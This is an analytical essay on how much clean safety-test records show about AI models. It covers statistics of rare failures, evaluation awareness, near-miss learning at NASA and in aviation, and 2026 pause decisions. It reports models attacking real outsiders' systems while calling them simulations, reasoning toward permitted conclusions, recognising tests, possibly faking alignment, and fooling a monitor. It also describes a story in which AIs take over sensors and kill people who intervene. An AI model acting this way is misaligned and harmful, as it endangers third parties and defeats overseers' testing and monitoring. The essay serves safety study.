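When a company releases a model or gives it safety research to do, its main evidence that the model is safe is usually that it has passed a set of tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company, and confirmed no case in which a model sabotaged safety research. How reassuring such a result is depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether the models would act the same way outside a test.

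### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails a certain kind of test with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

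If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of trials. If the rate were higher, they would see no failures less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A failure rate of 0.3% may be tolerable for flattery, but a model that does a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day at that rate. To lower the limit to one in a million, developers would need three million clean trials. The trials also have to be independent. If a model tends to respond the same way each time it is given a particular scenario, then 1,000 runs of ten scenarios are closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

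The limit applies only to situations like those that developers tested. In September 2026 Anthropic reported searching roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cases in which a model had entered real outside systems without permission. It found four serious incidents, about one per 120 million transcripts. But very few of those transcripts involved a hacking exercise accidentally connected to the internet. When Anthropic simulated such an exercise and made it impossible to solve by permitted means, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

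### A model that waits for its chance

The rule of three treats failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. An AI planning a treacherous turn would instead fail only when it misjudged its chances. Suppose developers think there is a 10% probability that training has produced a model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed, and that any other model always passes. If the first kind slips in a fraction *s* of tests, the probability that they have such a model after *n* clean tests is:

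$$P = \frac{0.1\,(1-s)^n}{0.1\,(1-s)^n + 0.9}$$

The table shows the result after 300 clean tests.

| How often such a model slips | Chance that it passes all 300 tests | Probability that developers have such a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tests | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% of tests | 74% | 7.6% |
| 0.01% of tests | 97% | 9.7% |

Tests would almost certainly expose a harmful model that is clumsy, so a clean record is strong evidence against having one. A competent harmful model passes nearly as often as a harmless one, so developers would need about 30,000 clean tests to reduce the probability that they have one to 0.5%. If early systems are clumsy and later ones competent, tests are most informative about the least dangerous systems.

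This also helps to explain why clean tests do so little to settle the argument. Suppose two people start with estimates of 1% and 50% instead of 10%. If a dangerous model would slip in 1% of tests, 300 clean tests lower their estimates to 0.05% and 4.7%, and both can agree that the danger has fallen a great deal. If it would slip in only 0.01% of tests, their estimates end up at about 1% and 49%, almost unchanged.

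Gradualists can answer that evidence about a clumsy model also bears on its successor. Suppose the clumsy model has passed its tests, leaving a 0.5% probability that it is the dangerous kind. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the successor has the same disposition, and that otherwise developers have to go back to their original estimate of 10%. The probability that the successor is dangerous is then 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.4%. If the chance of a shared disposition is only 20%, that probability is 8.1%. The value of the early tests therefore depends on how likely the successor is to share the clumsy model's disposition, which the tests do not measure.

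Failures are also hard to interpret. In the example, a single failure would prove the model was dangerous, but real models also make ordinary mistakes. If a harmless model fails one test in 1,000, one failure raises the probability that the model is the clumsy schemer from 10% to 53%. The same failure lowers the probability that it is the competent schemer to about 1%, because a model that careful makes fewer visible mistakes than a harmless one.

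### Distance from the nearest trial

Neither calculation says how much weaker the evidence becomes as people move away from what they have tested. *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (2011), by the economist Steven Callander, offers one way to think about this. Callander imagined people choosing among options arranged along a line, who know only how the options they have already tried turned out. The outcomes follow a random path, so neighbouring options tend to give similar results. For an option at a distance *d* beyond the last one that anybody has tried, the uncertainty about its outcome is:

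$$\text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Here *σ* measures how sharply outcomes vary along the line. An option four times as far beyond the last trial is twice as uncertain. An option between two earlier trials is less uncertain, because people have results on both sides of it. In the middle of a gap of length *d*, the uncertainty is half what it would be at a distance *d* beyond the last trial.

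The model partly fits the dispute about AI, because a critical try involves a system more capable than any that people have tested, so nobody has results at that level. In the model, taking ten small steps instead of one large one doesn't make the destination any less uncertain at the start, but it lets people see each outcome and stop if the results get worse.

Callander's model is too optimistic in other respects. Its explorers survive every trial and see its true result. Outcomes on the line never change abruptly, but an AI's behavior would if it turned on people once it could win. The line also stays the same while people explore it, whereas an AI may respond to being tested.

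It is not obvious how to measure the distance between a safe test and a dangerous situation. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut treats the move from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift, even if nothing else about the model or its task has changed. He gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an AI has to jump over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. A person would hardly have noticed the difference between the levels, but collecting the coin and reaching the wall, which had called for the same behaviour throughout training, now called for different behaviour.

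Plaut proposes training AI systems to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help. In CoinRun, simple rules such as asking whenever the AI was unsure of its next move helped somewhat. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Plaut accepts that an AI with bad intentions would avoid asking, and offers the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such a system.

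### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. It can make a test and a real situation very different for the model even when they look the same to its developers. If the clumsy schemer recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 30 tests it doesn't recognise. The probability that developers have such a model then falls from 10% to 7.6%, rather than to 0.5% as it would if the model recognised none of the tests.

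Models seem to have quickly become more aware that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files that would grade their work.

Noticing a test is a problem when it changes behaviour. A person may realise that an exam question is artificial and still answer honestly, but Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also say that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

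We often can't tell exactly what a model is aware of. In one case OpenAI describes, a model called its situation both an evaluation and a training environment. Another model wrote about reward, grades and scores as if they were much the same. Such a model, like the late checkpoint of o3, may behave differently where it expects no grade.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

Most evidence on this question comes from artificial tests, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute got some from a real incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project maintained by a real person who had no part in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the attempt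 did no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called the maintainer a simulated character.

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that, the attack resulted from a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

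After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic separately replayed the same incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

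The model's behaviour is partly defensible. The replays really were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. Hacking exercises often contain simulated people, and developers would normally put a prohibition in their instructions, not in a summary. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in this experiment often said yes and attacked anyway. The gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

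Mythos 5's arguments are harder to defend. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were careless errors, some should have pointed the other way. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, so lack of ability does not explain them either. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish its task, though they had no access to its training and call their evidence for the cause indirect.

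They then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
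| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 failed any of the 100 exercises. If the exercises are independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on each model's failure rate for exercises of this kind. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. Its score is therefore poor evidence about its successors, and the failure rate rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra.

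In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, did so much more often. They may stay within the limits of an exercise more often because they have learned to respect those limits, or because they have become better at recognising when someone is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

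Astra's test may have made it look more dangerous than it is, rather than safer. In 89% of its runs, it said that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. The researchers still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Some models also say this in real use, and Mythos 5 said it while attacking a real person.

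### Models that took reality for a simulation

In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a similar set of cases, in which Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed.

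Its main reason was a comparison in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to read that evidence differently.

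Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its limits about as often as before. When told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, however, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

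The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% after three. A short test that states a rule just before a temptation could therefore make a model look much more obedient than it would be on a task lasting many hours.

The evidence from the other models is more mixed. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but stopped its attack as soon as it realised the mistake. In most replays it carried on, so the original outcome is weak evidence of good character. Anthropic thinks it may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised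 the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide its actions or pursued a goal beyond its exercise, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of anything like a plan to take over, but better evidence about the limits of testing. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of misconduct this serious, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. One of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

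New tests have not shown clearly how much later models have improved. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. In the institute's simulations, they tried to deliver harmful code in 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively. The tests counted somewhat different actions, but the results are so far apart that neither set is a reliable estimate of how often the models would misbehave in real use.

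### Models that think about their own training

A model can also treat training as a special situation. Hobbhahn reports that some models reason during reinforcement learning about how the training rewards them, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that later models might pretend to be aligned during training. A model could behave well in training to keep its goals from being changed. This might do no harm if its goals were the ones its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could preserve them in the same way. Developers would see good behaviour in either case, so they would need other evidence to tell which goals the model had.

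A model that wrote down such reasoning would count as both clumsy and informative in the earlier calculation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly say that researchers can still study such thinking directly in current models.

Shah doubts that the examples of scheming found so far show much about the danger he worries about, a competent AI with ambitious goals of its own. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the models often seem to be playing an incompetent science-fiction villain. In other cases, he said, the model is protecting a value that an aligned model might also protect. If he is right, some of the slips researchers record come from a less dangerous kind of model than the one they are looking for, and finding fewer of those slips would not show that the dangerous kind had become rarer.

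Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Shah said that researchers once wanted to add more writing about alignment to a model's training data so that it could help with their work, but many now prefer to remove it, partly so that a model does not learn in detail which safeguards to expect. Removing it might also leave a model knowing less about how people test it, but a capable agent can find things out for itself. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in April 2026 UK AISI placed an agent in a closed environment and took some measures to conceal who was running it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

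## Do organisations learn from small failures in time?

A test or an incident helps only if somebody draws the right lesson from it and acts before the next model arrives. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah expected AI researchers to do both, rather than just "hack around" a failure and redeploy the system. He also expected the institutions that build AI to be careful, because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. But he said historical case studies, or studies of AI researchers, could change his mind about how the field would handle problems.

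In a later online exchange, Shah described the kind of failure he had in mind. A company trains a language model to take orders in restaurants, and customers discover that it gives them a free meal if they mention a recent break-up. The company expects the model to adapt, but two days later has lost millions of dollars and puts people back on the tills. After a few months, its engineers find that in training the model could influence tips but not prices, so it learned to value tips 100 times as much as other money. It gave away meals because guilty customers tip well. Safety researchers then use the case to explain how a capable system can pursue the wrong goal.

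Kokotajlo replied that a few months could be too long if AI was improving quickly. He also imagined a company whose new model is much more capable than its last. Outsiders warn that the model may already be deceiving people. The company answers that progress has been gradual and nothing similar has gone wrong on a smaller scale, so any fault will be mild, and it releases the model. Shah thought this quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, though the extreme stakes would make him think about how much risk to accept. A belief in gradualism can therefore make a company less careful when it most needs to check whether that belief is true.

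### How people judge a narrow escape

A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from such events. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different.

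In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. Giving managers accurate statistics may therefore not be enough to make them cautious.

An example with invented numbers shows what they miss. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a spacecraft's seals have a serious design flaw. Sound seals are damaged on 5% of flights but always hold. Flawed seals are damaged on 30% of flights, and one in ten of those flights ends in disaster. The spacecraft then returns safely with damaged seals.

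| What the engineers take into account | Probability of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Only that the spacecraft came back | 19.5% |
| That it came back with damaged seals | 57% |
| That this has now happened on two flights | 88% |

The same flight is slightly reassuring if you count it as a success but alarming if you look at the damage. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement when a command from its long-running model happened to time out, and it rated the incident as minor.

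People in some organisations often don't recognise near misses. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% correctly identified a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. But leaders can improve reporting. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of problems on unmanned NASA flights. Staff reported more near misses when NASA put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the importance of the project.

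### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known case of an organisation misreading near misses is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets against hot gas. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had responded to damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Engineers would look for the cause and make a repair, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. Then the damage would recur. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra seal.

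Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that a second O-ring held each time, so NASA waived its own requirements and kept flying while it worked on the problem. Vaughan says in the film that staff were not rushing to solve it, because even the worst damage so far had not caused a failure.

Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Staff noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had accepted before instead of with the original standard. Each review loosened the standard a little, without anyone ever having to decide to abandon it. This happened more easily because no single flight looked much worse than the last.

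The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident put more blame on managers than Vaughan does. It found that NASA rejected its engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable, and played down the growing problem in briefings. If the commission is right, managers who listened to their engineers might have prevented the disaster. Vaughan's account is more worrying for AI companies, because it suggests that conscientious people who follow their procedures can reach the same result.

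The final launch also took place in colder weather than any before it. Engineers warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. Years of successful flights had given NASA little evidence about how the seals would behave at that temperature.

NASA had an unusually clear opportunity to learn from the Challenger accident. But in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after insulating foam struck the wing, and foam had been coming off for years. Vaughan describes both accidents as a "gradual slide into disaster" with early warnings that people misread. NASA had fixed the O-rings but hadn't changed how it judged recurring damage, so the repair didn't help with a different fault.

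These are the sort of case studies that Shah said might change his mind, and they count against his view. But they can't show how often organisations fail in this way, because people write books about disasters and rarely about faults that engineers quietly fixed.

### Why aviation learns better

Airlines have a much better record. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped making the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

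In 1976 the United States set up a national system for reporting aviation near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, does not learn who made a report. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. NASA runs one of the most admired systems for learning from near misses, yet it misread those in its own shuttle programme. This suggests that good arrangements matter at least as much as good staff.

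Nuclear regulators have a method for avoiding the error that Dillon and Tinsley found. In the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which a speaker discussed at a US National Academies workshop, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely an event at a power station was to lead to serious reactor damage. An event can therefore count as serious even if luck prevented any harm. Another speaker at the workshop described blind spots that keep many near misses out of reporting systems.

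AI companies already have some of what makes aviation safer. They see many survivable incidents and often have better records of them than an airline would, including the model's written reasoning. They can often replay what the model did, too. But they have much more control than airlines over what outsiders learn. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence emerged soon afterwards that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

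Aviation also has advantages that better reporting would not give AI. An airliner stays in service for decades, so lessons about it remain useful, whereas companies replace AI models within months. Many of aviation's lessons came from investigating crashes, but a failed critical try with AI would leave nobody able to investigate.

Even in aviation, people sometimes understand a danger and act too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the plane's software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, before the fix was ready.

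### A world in which people repair every small failure

NASA and the FAA could have made better use of what they knew. In 2021 Christiano imagined a future in which people respond to AI failures more competently than he expected but still lose control.

In his story, AI systems come to run factories, investments and armies. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt its communications so that everything there looks fine.

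People find these problems and correct them. They penalise an adviser whose profits later turn out to be fraudulent, audit the auditors, and use satellites to check what is happening in cities. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually look wrong to people, and for a long time this makes the world safer and richer.

But AI systems also build and maintain the sensors, and they design machines that nobody understands. People train other AI systems to warn them of danger, and those systems always find something frightening to report. Eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones, so people stop listening. In the end, AI systems take over the sensors and make them report good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

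Each repair fixed the failure that prompted it, but all the repairs also taught the systems to prevent reports of trouble. While people could check the reports themselves, preventing reports was nearly the same as preventing trouble. Wentworth worries about faults that developers overlook, but the people in this story noticed every early fault and later ran out of ways to notice new ones.

For some time they could still have shut everything down, but a country that did this alone would have become militarily weak. In his 2019 interview, Shah had mentioned a similar possibility, in which people slowly hand the economy over to AI systems that never deceive them.

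Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He thought it made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to incomprehensible in about three years. He thought a much slower change would be much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the underlying problem, probably with help from AI. The story is useful mainly because it shows that people can have a good record of repairs and still lose control.

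### Whether a warning would move governments

The people in Christiano's story needed governments to slow down together. Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) argues that even a frightening incident would probably not make them do so. In early 2021, Soares advised people concerned about AI to use the COVID pandemic as practice by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities to study them.

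Soares thought that banning gain-of-function research should be far easier than restricting AI, because hardly anyone makes money from the research, governments often pay for it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet by late 2022, governments had not agreed on a global ban, and the US government was still funding the research. Soares had some sympathy with the reply that sensible advisers would have more influence once they were more senior. But he thought that anyone who relies on governments to respond to a warning has to explain why those advisers would do so much better next time.

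Several readers objected that he was relying on one case. Governments acted strongly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. They also track dangerous asteroids and prepared for the Y2K computer bug without waiting for a disaster. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence. Another suggested that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if no law changed.

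That last reply shows how Shah and Soares could both be right, since Shah's claim was about researchers and Soares's was about governments. In 2022 a prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist cited the Hugging Face incident in an essay calling for slower development, though he had been worried since 2023.

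*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that warning shots now look more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed, but that almost nobody is planning how to use one. Planning matters most for ambiguous events, which people can easily explain away.

### When it pays to adopt a technology slowly

In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman published a model of how quickly society should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, the technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but the damage it could do grows with its power. If a disaster reveals the danger, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back to the old one.

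While no disaster happens, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they start with a probability *μ*₀ that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology reveals itself at an average rate of *λ* a year. After *t* quiet years, the probability that it is dangerous is:

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

If the probability that a technology will cause a disaster starts at 20%, and such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, the probability falls to 12% after two years without one and to 5% after five. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, and usually faster as confidence grows. Adoption should begin where mistakes would do least harm. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because an irreversible mistake would do more damage.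 Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly, since other people bear part of the damage.

Another invented example shows why irreversibility matters. A technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. Waiting a year gives up one year's benefits but allows small, harmless trials that may expose the danger. If they do, nobody adopts the technology.

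| Damage if the technology is dangerous | Chance that trials expose the danger | Average value of adopting now | Average value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, because people can undo it | 50% | 78 | 71 |
| 300, because they can't | 50% | 20 | 42 |
| 300, because they can't | 0% | 20 | 12 |

Waiting does more harm than good if people can undo the damage. If they can't, waiting doubles the value, provided that the trials can expose the danger. If the trials can't, waiting only delays the benefits.

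Years without incidents would not expose an AI that behaves well until it can take over. The case for gradual adoption therefore depends on using the extra time both to watch what happens and to do research that could reveal such an AI.

### The decisions on pausing in 2026

Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

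Its critics reply that every company can reason this way, so none ever stops. A November 2026 statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

Vaughan's research suggests another reason to make such promises early. A company that decides in advance when it will stop has a fixed standard to judge itself against later, when stopping has become expensive. Anthropic gave up part of that protection as its models became more dangerous, much as NASA waived its rules on O-rings. Both organisations relaxed a safety rule when keeping it would have meant stopping. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed its policy openly and because of its competitors, whereas NASA had come to accept as safe a fault that had not yet killed anyone.

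In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

His strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. People will also need aligned AI to stop dangerous agents that others build. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI by building more of it. The reasoning makes sense for a company whose rivals will not stop, but it becomes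 weaker if all the companies slow down, because there would be less to defend against.

OpenAI paused both after its long-running model misbehaved and after the Hugging Face incident, which supports Shah's expectation that researchers will respond to problems they can see. But OpenAI was also speeding up. Kahn reports that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, and each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.
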